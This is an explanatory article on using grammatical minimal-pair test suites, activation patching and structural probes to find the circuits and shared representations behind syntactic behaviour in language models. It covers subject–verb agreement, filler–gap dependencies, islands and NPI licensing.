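# Using syntactic test suites to locate circuits and shared representations in language models

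## What grammatical test suites measure, and the model parts they are linked to

A syntactic test suite is a collection of sentences for checking how closely a language model's predictions follow the grammar of a language. Most suites consist of minimal pairs, which are two sentences or sentence openings that differ only in the feature under test. Researchers run the model on both members of each pair and compare the probabilities, a procedure called targeted syntactic evaluation. Computational linguists built the first suites to find out what language models learn about grammar from text alone. Because the members of a pair differ in only one respect, researchers now also use them to help locate the parts of a network that produce its grammatical choices, and to check whether different constructions or languages depend on the same parts.

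Here is one such pair, with an asterisk marking the ungrammatical member:

- The key to the cabinets is on the table.
- \*The key to the cabinets are on the table.

In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb has to be singular because its subject is "key", even though the plural "cabinets" stands right beside it. A noun like "cabinets", which comes between subject and verb and may lead to the wrong verb form, is called a distractor (many papers write "attractor"). A language model takes in text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To test whether it chooses the right verb, researchers give it "The key to the cabinets" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". Suppose these are 0.08 and 0.02 (the figures are invented). The model passes because "is" has the higher probability. The remaining 0.90, which goes to words like "was" and "in", doesn't affect the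 score. When researchers write that a model "prefers" one form, they mean only that it gives that form a higher probability than the other.

### Surprisal and the two scoring styles

Papers often report the same numbers as surprisals. The surprisal of a word w in a context C is its negative log probability, which Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, write as

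S(w | C) = −log₂ p(w | C)

In the invented example, "is" has a surprisal of about 3.6 bits and "are" about 5.6. The 2-bit gap means that "is" is four times as likely. Psycholinguists like surprisal because it predicts how much difficulty people have reading each word. It is also convenient for scoring because logarithms turn products into sums, so the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

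This makes it easy to compare whole sentences instead of single words. Write C for "The key to the cabinets". The log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one is then

[log p(is | C) − log p(are | C)] + [log p(on the table | C is) − log p(on the table | C are)]

The words in C occur in both sentences, so they cancel. The first bracket is the next-word comparison. The second depends on what follows the verb, and it can outweigh the first. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give the example of "The cats are numerous" and "\*The cats is numerous". "Are numerous" may be so much likelier than "is numerous" that the grammatical sentence scores higher even if the model ranks "is" above "are" directly after "The cats". *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) scores everything from the verb onward given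 the shared opening, which is equivalent to comparing whole sentences because the opening cancels.

Next-word comparison works only when a single word makes the sentence wrong and the words before it determine which form is right, as Marvin and Linzen (2018) point out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. For example, "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "\*Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the two differ in their first word and the error appears only at "ever". Marvin and Linzen therefore compared whole sentences. Another option, which Warstadt and colleagues call the two-prefix method, is to compare the probability of the same later word after each of the two openings. Warstadt and colleagues ran all three methods on the parts of their data that allow it, and average accuracies were similar. One exception was Transformer-XL, one of their four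 models, which did much worse on agreement under whole-sentence scoring, apparently because of irrelevant words at the end of the sentence.

The choice of scoring method matters more for work on a model's internals than those averages suggest. A next-word comparison measures the model's preference from a single prediction at one position, so that is the only place to look for an intervention's effect. An intervention can change a whole-sentence score through any of several words, and researchers then have to work out which.

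### The main suites

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, started this line of work by testing LSTMs on English subject–verb agreement, using about 1.35 million training and test items from Wikipedia. LSTMs are an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward. Their language model, trained only to predict the next word, chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of cases overall, but it did worse than chance on the sentences with the most distractors. A far larger Google model chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with just one distractor.

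Sentences like these are rare in ordinary text, automatic parsers are more likely to make mistakes on them, and natural sentences contain many uncontrolled cues. Marvin and Linzen used templates instead. A simple template consists of "the", a noun from one list (author, pilot) and a verb from another (laughs, smiles), and a program generates every combination. This gave them about 350,000 pairs covering agreement, reflexive pronouns and words like "ever". *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a review of research on syntax in neural language models, credits them with the term "targeted syntactic evaluation".

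BLiMP, a suite by Warstadt and colleagues, applies the template method to much more of English. It has 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 categories, with a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Each paradigm isolates one contrast, so "that chair/\*chairs" and "\*that/those chairs" belong to different paradigms even though both concern determiner-noun agreement. Twenty people judged five pairs from every paradigm. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, while individuals matched it 88.6% of the time. Papers usually quote the lower figure as human performance.

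*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's template-generated sentences have little structural variety and often make poor sense. Warstadt and colleagues concede that their generator occasionally produces sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both members of such a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This is a fair defence of the score, but it is less helpful to someone looking for components, because a part of the network that responds to a template's recurring patterns can easily be mistaken for one that responds to grammar.

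*SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) provides a website and command-line tools for running tests designed more like psychology experiments. The 34 suites that Hu and colleagues assembled are small, typically 20 to 30 items each, but every item appears in several conditions, and the model must get a whole set of inequalities right. In one agreement suite, it must rank "is" above "are" after "The author near the senators" and also "are" above "is" after "The authors near the senator". A model that always favours "is" would fail every one of these items, although it would get half of a balanced set of simple pairs right. Random guessing scores about 25% across the suites, compared with 50% on BLiMP. The suites cover only 16 of the 47 phenomena that Hu and colleagues counted in a standard syntax textbook.

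Similar resources now exist for many other languages. *SLING* (2022) takes natural sentences from a Chinese treebank (a corpus with hand-annotated sentence structure) and applies rules written by a linguist to make the ungrammatical versions. *RuBLiMP* (2024) contains 45,000 Russian pairs of 45 types. The 25 models tested on it handled agreement and word-form contrasts better than structural relations, negation or tense. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) uses sets of three instead of pairs, because a Georgian noun in the relevant position could be nominative, ergative or dative, and the correct form must score higher than both of the others.

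*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) has the widest coverage so far, with more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, all of them about agreement. A program finds a subject and its verb in a treebank, then swaps in a form with a different number, person or gender. The swap doesn't always produce an error. Turkish verbs mark the plural only optionally, for example, so a plural subject can take a singular verb. To avoid treating such sentences as errors, the program counts how often the features match in real text. When a plural subject precedes its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch and 16.1% of the time in Turkish. Without this check, a model could lose marks for preferring a grammatical Turkish sentence.

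### Four phenomena that keep coming back

Most work on model internals covers a few constructions. The table gives a BLiMP pair for each, with the accuracies Warstadt and colleagues reported for a 5-gram model (which predicts each word from the previous four), OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and individual people.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
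| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Filler–gap dependency | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Syntactic island | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| NPI licensing | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |

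In a filler–gap dependency, a word such as "what" appears in one place but is interpreted in another, here the empty position after "find". If "that" replaces "what", "find" has no object. An island is a phrase that a filler cannot normally leave, so "which" cannot move to the front of the question and leave "bikes" behind. Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words like "ever" and "any" that need a licensing context such as negation. "The truck has ever tipped over" is ungrammatical because it has no such context.

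Later models have done better, but unevenly. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models. In the BLiMP results it collected, the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for islands and NPIs, so the order of difficulty in the table is largely unchanged.

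### What is inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind virtually all current language models. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't replace the vector at a position. It computes something from it and adds the result:

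vector ← vector + output of the attention heads
vector ← vector + output of the MLP block

The running total at each position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

An attention head computes a weight for each token up to the current position and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens into the current vector. When the next word is a verb, a head may give most of its weight to the subject, even a distant one. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or 9,216 in all. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it responds.

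In the cabinet sentence, the model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinets", because that is the last token. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so they must carry the grammatical number of "key" there. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes the residual stream as a bottleneck because information from the input must be present at some token in every layer's stream to reach the output. The number information can therefore be found somewhere in each layer, though it may not be neatly localized.

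Researchers use "component" for any part of a model they can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block or a neuron. A unit is smaller, a single coordinate of an activation vector. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, so its residual stream has 76,800 units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) search these units for the ones that respond most to a grammatical contrast.

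### Behaving, encoding and using

Papers don't always distinguish three questions about the cabinet sentence: whether the model ranks "is" above "are", whether an observer could tell from its activations that the subject is singular, and whether its choice of verb depends on that information. Millière divides the literature along the same lines, into behavioural, probing and interventional studies.

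Linzen and colleagues trained a 50-unit LSTM to predict the number of an upcoming verb and plotted its activity word by word. One unit tracked the number of the main subject throughout, while another tracked the number of the most recent noun. In a sentence with a distractor, these numbers differ and require different verb forms. The plots show that the network encodes both numbers, but not which one drives the prediction. Finding that out would require changing a unit's value and checking whether the predicted verb number changes.

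The usual test of whether a model encodes a feature is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover that feature from the model's activations. Of the 147 probing-based studies that Graichen and colleagues coded, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial differences between phenomena. Behavioural scores vary considerably between phenomena. If probes measured what a model uses, their results would probably match the behavioural pattern more closely. Interventions directly test whether a model uses the information, but only 19% of the studies in the review include any.

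### Circuits and shared representations

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. As a made-up example, a circuit for the cabinet pair might consist of a head that moves the number of "key" to the last position and a few MLP neurons that respond to "singular" there by raising the probability of "is" and "has". The word can mean something else in older work. Hu and colleagues sort their 34 suites into six "syntactic circuits", which are groups of tests that seem to call for similar processing, not parts of a network.

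A representation is shared between two constructions, or two languages, if the same components or the same direction in activation space carry the relevant feature in both. BLiMP classifies "These casseroles disgust Kayla", "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Rachelle had bought that chair" as three different kinds of agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues test whether models also treat such constructions separately, using BLiMP for English and SLING, RuBLiMP and MultiBLiMP for other languages. Sharing comes in degrees, and in a trivial sense everything in a transformer is shared, since every sentence goes through the same layers. A claim of sharing is therefore informative only if the common part is small and the overlap is larger than expected by chance. Overlap is also weaker evidence than transfer, where an intervention developed on one construction changes the model's choice in another.

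### Why a score cannot tell a rule from a set of heuristics

A model can score well on a grammatical test without having learned much grammar. Linzen and colleagues trained a version of their network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order. It still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time, because most sentences are short and the subject is often right next to the verb.

Suites with distractors are harder to pass with a simple heuristic, but some heuristics still succeed. Take Marvin and Linzen's template "The farmer(s) near the parent(s) smile(s)", with all four combinations of singular and plural. A model that agrees with the nearest noun gets two of the four right, and so does one that always chooses the singular. A model that agrees with the first noun gets all four right, as does a model that identifies the subject. Separating those two requires another template,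 such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun is not the subject of "smiles". The LSTM that Marvin and Linzen tested scored 99% there, which counts strongly against the first-noun heuristic. But the nearest-noun heuristic passes this template, and a model that uses the nearest noun after verbs like "knew" and the first noun elsewhere passes both. With each new template, a combination of heuristics has to be more elaborate to pass them all. Eventually a general rule becomes the simpler explanation, but no finite list of sentences can establish exactly when.

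GPT-2 scores 99.6% on BLiMP's anaphor agreement pairs ("Many girls insulted themselves/\*herself"). But it fell to chance in a test by Lee and Schuster, described by Millière, where a reflexive has to agree with a more distant noun and another noun comes in between. Its errors came from agreeing with the closest noun phrase. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) argues that the standard tests rely on a small group of hand-picked verbs, and finds that models do worse on agreement when unlikely verbs are included.

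Warstadt and colleagues use their own filler–gap results to caution against looking only at a model's successes. Four of their paradigms test the choice between "that" and a word like "what". The models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it contained a gap it shouldn't have. The successes alone would suggest that the models link "what" to its gap, but a real generalisation about that link ought to cover both cases.

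Looking inside the model helps with this problem but doesn't remove it. In the farmer template, a first-noun heuristic and a true subject rule would both carry number from "farmer" to the verb, so exchanging the activations at "farmer" would flip the verb's number in both cases. Only sentences in which the first noun is not the subject can separate the two, whether the evidence comes from an intervention or a score.

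## Turning test items into pairs that allow interventions

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a base input, replace one activation with the value that the same component had on a source input, and measure how the prediction changes. The two inputs therefore have to differ somewhere before the prediction, but the sentences in the usual agreement pair do not. For example, "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and its ungrammatical partner with "are" share the same five words before the verb, so the activations on those words are also the same, and copying them across changes nothing.

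Some pairs do differ early, such as "No students have ever lived here" and "\*Most students have ever lived here". Patching activations from the "Most" sentence into the "No" sentence might well make "ever" less likely. But the ungrammatical sentence doesn't show which word the model should predict instead, so the intervention has no target word.

For this reason Arora and colleagues based their benchmark, CausalGym, on SyntaxGym and not on BLiMP, although BLiMP has far more examples. In CausalGym both members of a pair are grammatical openings, and each has its own correct next word:

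- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

In the original SyntaxGym item, the openings "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senator" differ in both nouns, because SyntaxGym gives the distractor the opposite number from the subject. If a swap between these openings flipped the verb, it could have carried the number of either noun. CausalGym keeps the distractor fixed, so only the subject differs.

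SyntaxGym's suites are also too small to train some interpretability methods and still leave a separate test set. Arora and colleagues turned each part of a sentence into a slot, filled the slots with material from different items, and manually removed options that produced doubtful sentences. This gave them 29 tasks, 28 from SyntaxGym and a new one on "he" and "she". They dropped two suites on centre embedding (clauses nested inside clauses) because they could not make pairs of grammatical sentences from them.

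Some research questions rule out pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) study islands formed by joined verb phrases. "I saw what she looked down and saw" can end with a full stop, whereas "\*I saw what she baked cookies and won" has no grammatical continuation. They always use the ungrammatical sentence as the base and the grammatical one as the source. The intervention can then make the model treat an unacceptable extraction as acceptable, but the reverse intervention would have no correct next word as its target.

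### One agreement item, step by step

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, adapted the CausalGym templates to study agreement in Pythia, a family of openly released models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. The contrast in their main template is the number of the subject:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
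| Base | The | guard | near | the | doctors | is |
| Source | The | guards | near | the | doctors | are |

Each activation has to go into the matching position. If the tokenizer split "guards" into "guard" and "s", the source would be one token longer, and "near" in one sentence would line up with "s" in the other. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using only nouns whose singular and plural forms are each a single token. The verbs also have to be single tokens, since the model predicts one token at a time. Arora and colleagues instead match the last token of each slot, which allows longer words, though the last token of a split word may not be comparable to a whole word.

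The next step is to balance the pairs. The subjects come from 16 nouns and the distractors from 16 nouns for human roles, both in singular and plural, linked by one of six prepositions. Yao and colleagues generated 400 pairs for finding components, balanced for subjects and distractors. If every singular subject came with a plural distractor and vice versa, a component that encoded the opposite of the distractor's number would look the same as one that encoded the subject's number. Arora and colleagues also balance the direction of the swap by sampling 200 pairs and using each one twice, with base and source exchanged the second time.

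Yao and colleagues tested the components on a separate set of 192 pairs. These sentences are new but use the same nouns and template, so success on them is only weak evidence that a component would work with other words or structures. The researchers therefore prepared further sets with 13 new subjects (lawyer, nurse, painter) or 36 new verb pairs (runs/run, knows/know), and others with a different structure, such as "The guard that the doctor liked" or just "The guard".

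Some of the additions matter more than they appear to. In the main template, the subject is always the second token and the first noun. "At the office, the guards near the doctors" breaks both regularities, and a heuristic that matches the verb to the first noun would wrongly use "office". With an adverb at the end, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the model has to predict the verb from the position of an adverb instead of a noun.

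Their last set consists of 80 openings from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They edited each one by hand to switch its subject and verb between singular and plural, so "The origins of Imagism are" became "The origin of Imagism is". Hand editing doesn't always give a clean contrast. One pair consists of "The method and timing of mowing is" and "The methods and timing of mowing are", but two nouns joined by "and" normally take a plural verb, so both versions would normally use "are".

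### Checking the behaviour first

Before looking for the components behind a preference, researchers have to establish that the model has it. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets both members right:

p(is | The guard …) > p(are | The guard …) and
p(are | The guards …) > p(is | The guards …)

Early in training, at step 512, the Pythia models tested preferred the singular verb whether the subject was singular or plural. When a pair counted as correct only if the model got both sentences right, none of the models reached 2%.

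Accuracy doesn't show how strong a preference is, so they also compute a log-probability gap, which they call the agreement gap. For a base sentence b with correct verb v_b, and a source sentence s with correct verb v_s, the two gaps are

G_b = average of log [p(v_b | b) / p(v_s | b)]
G_s = average of log [p(v_b | s) / p(v_s | s)]

A model that handles agreement has a positive G_b and a negative G_s. If "is" has a probability of 0.08 and "are" 0.02 after the base sentence, that sentence contributes log 4, or about 1.39 (natural log). The final version of Pythia-1B gets 94.8% of pairs right and has a gap of 3.48, which corresponds to a typical ratio of about 32 to 1. On the WikiText pairs, the gap is 4.29 for the original sentences and a smaller 3.75 (with the sign reversed) for the edited ones, possibly because the edited sentences are a little less natural.

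The size of the gap matters because researchers often report an intervention's effect as a fraction of it. When the gap is close to zero, the fraction becomes unstable, so Yao and colleagues leave the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of attention heads. Researchers who skip the check can also find an effect where there is no behaviour to explain. The smallest Pythia model scored 38%, below chance, on one CausalGym task with "ever", yet a trained intervention still had a large effect on its predictions.

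### The wh-licensing interaction

Filler–gap items need more care. After "I know what she saw" a full stop is right and "it" is wrong; after "I know that she saw" it is the other way round. But full stops are common, and many verbs can do without an object, so a model might expect a full stop for reasons unrelated to "what". Boguraev and Mahowald use a measure from earlier work by Wilcox and colleagues that compares both next words after both openings. With S for surprisal, it is

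wh-licensing = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(. | what) − S(. | that)]

The first bracket should be positive, because "what" makes an ordinary object more surprising. The second should be negative, because "what" makes a missing object less surprising. Here are two cases with invented surprisals, in bits:

| Opening | "it" | full stop |
|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 9 | 3 |
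| I know that she looked down and saw | 5 | 8 |
| I know what she drank whiskey and played | 7 | 7.5 |
| I know that she drank whiskey and played | 5 | 8 |

For "looked down and saw", the result is (9 − 5) − (3 − 8) = 9 bits. For "drank whiskey and played", which is an island, it is (7 − 5) − (7.5 − 8) = 2.5 bits. If full stops became 2 bits less surprising everywhere, both figures in the second bracket would drop by 2 and the result would not change.

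Rearranging the terms gives the log-probability gap after "what" minus the gap after "that", which in the first case is 6 − (−3) = 9. The interaction is therefore closely related to the agreement gap, but a positive value doesn't mean the model passes the item. In the island example, the interaction is positive even though the model slightly prefers "it" after "what". Its size does seem to be informative, though. Boguraev and Mahowald computed it for 33 joined verb phrases in 25 models, and its correlation with people's acceptability ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

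There is another reason to read these scores as expectations rather than judgments of grammaticality. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) object that some SyntaxGym filler–gap tests compare surprisals at a point where either sentence could still be completed grammatically. The same is true of some CausalGym items. For example, "I know what the uncle grabbed him" becomes grammatical if the next word is "with".

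### Why "any" and "ever" need another measure

Changing "The guard" to "The guards" makes "are" right and "is" wrong. Pairs that test negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "any" lack this symmetry. CausalGym has the pair "[No/The] consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown", where the expected next word is "any" in the version with "No" and "some" in the version with "The". "Any" is wrong in the version with "The", but "No" doesn't rule out "some" the way a singular subject rules out "are". The ratio of "any" to "some" therefore depends partly on how likely "some" is, which has little to do with licensing.

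Kumon and Yanaka instead follow one word across the two contexts. Writing p\* for a probability after activations have been exchanged in both directions, their measure for a single pair is

log { [p(any | No …) / p(any | The …)] × [p\*(any | The …) / p\*(any | No …)] }

Suppose "any" has a probability of 0.04 after the "No" opening and 0.005 after the other opening, a ratio of 8. If exchanging a component's activations changes nothing, the second ratio is 1/8, the product is 1 and the score is 0. If the exchange transfers the whole licensing effect, the two probabilities swap, so the second ratio is 8, the product is 64 and the score is about 4.2.

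Kumon and Yanaka show algebraically that if each filler–gap pair appears in both directions, this gives the same total as the measure Arora and colleagues use, which compares the two next words within one context. They use the NPI pairs in only one direction, so we can compare which components score highest for NPIs and for filler–gap dependencies, but not the scores themselves.

### Controls for distance and for the predicted word

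A component that matters for "who … liked" may carry any kind of information from an early word to a late one. To rule this out, researchers build control items of about the same length. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) fitted seven filler–gap constructions into one sequence of positions and added two controls. The table shows three of the constructions, their controls and one from Kumon and Yanaka.

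| Item | Opening | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who/that the man liked | full stop / him |
| Cleft | It was the boy/clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy/(nothing) the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Agreement control | The boy/boys that the man liked | is / are |
| Next-word control | Last night/Yesterday some/that man/boy ran/liked | full stop / him |
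| Capital-city control | Paris/Rome is the capital of | France / Italy |

In the next-word control, whether a full stop or "him" comes next depends only on the verb. The earlier words also vary but don't affect the answer, so if swapping activations at those words changed the prediction, the intervention would be acting on the output words rather than on a filler.

In the capital-city control, information about "Paris" has to travel roughly as far as information about "who" would, but the model retrieves a fact. A component that matters for "who" and not for "Paris" therefore does more than carry information over a distance. This is a fairly weak test, though, because a component that served every kind of grammatical dependency would also pass it. Only a grammatical control, such as agreement, could reveal that.

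Boguraev and colleagues fit every construction into one sequence of positions, so they can move an activation from a question to the matching position in a cleft. The drawback is that the cleft pair contrasts a noun phrase ("the boy") with an adjective ("clear"), so its members differ in more than whether a gap will follow. The researchers also made versions of each construction for people and for things ("who" and "what"), because this changes the filler without, on most accounts, changing the structure.

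### Templates, natural sentences and the choice of output words

Recurring words in a template can mislead a search for components, so Kumon and Yanaka use several fillers and several next words. For one of their test sets, they change both the template and the entire vocabulary. They point out that the people-and-things comparison by Boguraev and colleagues is not strictly an out-of-distribution test, because both versions share some next words. They have few NPIs to choose from, because only "any" and "ever" are allowed in all eight of their licensing contexts.

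Natural sentences would be a better check, but it is hard to find ones with a matching partner, so the samples are small. Kumon and Yanaka used 20 treebank sentences with embedded questions, and the attention heads that scored highest on the templates also scored highest on these sentences. This is reassuring, but 20 sentences of one construction provide little evidence about the other six.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, go furthest in the other direction. They compare many languages by translating a single prompt, "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", into each one and having the model supply the verb form. They accept an unnatural prompt so that positions line up. The prompt may also change the task, because similar text occurs in grammar books and conjugation tables, and a model could complete it from such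 tables without using the components that handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

### Unequal lengths and discarded items

Splitting words into tokens also distorts scores for whole sentences. Each additional token normally lowers a sentence's probability, which puts the longer sentence in a pair at a disadvantage. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, measured this effect on 35,000 Chinese pairs. Depending on the tokenizer, between a third and about two fifths of the pairs had sentences of unequal length. One model chose correctly in 88.2% of the pairs of equal length, 95.6% of those where the grammatical sentence was shorter, and 60.8% of those where it was longer. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens overcorrected, giving 66.2% when the grammatical sentence was shorter and 96.8% when it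 was longer.

Liu and colleagues propose dividing by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1. With the square root, the two figures are 87.6% and 81.6%. They prefer this to discarding unequal pairs, since a suite without them could hardly cover phenomena such as ellipsis, where one sentence has to be shorter. The method is of limited use for work on a model's internals because it corrects the score but leaves the positions misaligned, so researchers still have to filter the pairs or match them slot by slot. Kumon and Yanaka, who use BLiMP to test the effect of amplifying certain heads, keep only pairs with equal numbers of tokens.

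Many researchers also discard the items a model gets wrong, reasoning that a failed item can't show how the model succeeds. Gidi and colleagues first keep only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token, then remove the prompts for which the model doesn't produce the right form. They keep a language in the analysis of a given model if at least 50 prompts remain. Of the 34 initial languages, 29 remained for at least one model, with between 96 and 2,400 prompts for each combination of language and model.

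Both rounds of filtering limit what the results apply to. The first can remove verbs whose stem changes along with the ending, and the second removes languages that a model handles badly. Gidi and colleagues therefore describe their findings as being about successful conjugation, not a model's competence in a language. A filtered set also can't show whether errors come from the same components as correct answers. Yao and colleagues use the same evaluation pairs to check the model's behaviour and to test the circuit, so the roughly 5% that Pythia-1B gets wrong remain in their averages.

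## Reading grammatical information from activations

Probes are the simplest way to study a model's internals, because researchers only have to run the model on sentences and save its activations, without changing it. To build a probe for grammatical number, for example, they could save the vector just before the verb in a few thousand sentences, label each vector by whether the subject is singular or plural, fit one weight per coordinate to predict the label, and test the probe on new sentences.

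### The structural probe

Grammatical number needs only a two-way label, but the structure of a sentence is a whole tree. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's 2019 structural probe represents this tree by the number of links between each pair of words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its dependency tree, which links words to the words they depend on, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away despite being right next to "was" in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, because the words at distance 1 are the linked ones.

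The probe is a single matrix B. If h_i is the model's vector at word i, the predicted distance between words i and j is

d̂(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B on parsed sentences to minimize the average of |d(i, j) − d̂(i, j)|, where d(i, j) is the true number of links. B maps the vectors into a smaller space, so it can discard directions related to, say, word meaning.

Hewitt reports that squared distances work considerably better in practice than plain ones. There is also a geometric reason to use them. If each link were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the four links from "store" to "was" would put the two words at a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 by Pythagoras, which equals the number of links.

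To score the probe, researchers connect the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and calculate the fraction of true links it contains. This fraction, usually called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), ignores which word depends on which and the type of link between them. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the distances were designed to capture only the presence of a link, not its type or direction. Hewitt and Manning recover direction with a second matrix that predicts how deep each word is in the tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) instead breaks the score down by type of link, which shows how many subject–verb links a probe recovers despite being trained without those labels.

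Hewitt also tried the probe on subject-verb agreement, using BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words from the context on both sides. As he added plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, the subject and verb stayed close together in the probe's space, although the trees had other mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb. The result was much the same when the verb had the wrong number. Hewitt takes this as a sign that the model isn't just matching the verb to a noun of the same number. But it also means the probe can find the right subject when the agreement is wrong.

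### Why probes need controls

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a good score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model encodes. Hewitt writes that a probe only tests whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe". One check is to train the same probe on vectors that contain no information about context. Hewitt and Manning did this with the lowest layer of an older model, ELMo, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, and the probe could not learn to build trees from those vectors.

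Another check is a control task. In the version that Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, the probe has to learn arbitrary labels assigned to each word in the vocabulary. If it does this nearly as well as the real task, it is flexible enough to memorise, and its score on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes usually do well on the real task and badly on the control task, which is a large part of their appeal.

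Even among small probes, the design affects the score. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an equally small parser. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, but the structural probe scored higher on a second measure. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) says that probes and parsers differ mainly in the researcher's intent. A UUAS of 80%, for example, therefore depends on both the model and the probe, and it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the model.

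### Do clearer trees go with better grammar?

If models use the trees that probes recover, we might expect models with more recoverable trees to do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this relationship in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntactic probes on parsed text from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus:

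- the structural probe
- an orthogonal version, which rotates the vectors and then rescales each coordinate
- a head-word probe, which picks out the word that each word depends on and so recovers direction as well

They used each probe at the layer where it did best, which for most models was in the first half of the network. (Graichen and colleagues found that studies most often name the middle layers.) They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and compared their scores with each model's accuracy on the minimal pairs.

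A correlation between syntactic probe performance and BLiMP accuracy could be misleading, because a better model's activations may be more informative about everything, including syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. GloVe vectors are an older kind of word representation that ignores context, so sentence structure doesn't help with this task. If the control probe's performance predicts BLiMP accuracy as well as that of the syntactic probes, syntax probably doesn't explain the correlation.

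The regression they fitted is

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × syntactic probe score + β₂ × control score

first without the last term and then with it. These are the results for BLiMP as a whole:

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p | Adjusted R² | β₁ with control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.214 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 | 0.700 |

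A slope of 0.133 means that when the probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links, BLiMP accuracy is 1.3 points higher on average. None of the slopes is statistically significant. The only overall score that significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy came from the control probe trained at the head-word probe's best layers, with a slope of 0.043 (p = 0.031).

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict performance on these tests at all, which is slightly stronger than the overall regression supports. The 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relationship remains possible. Thirty-two models is also a small sample, especially since many come from the same few families.

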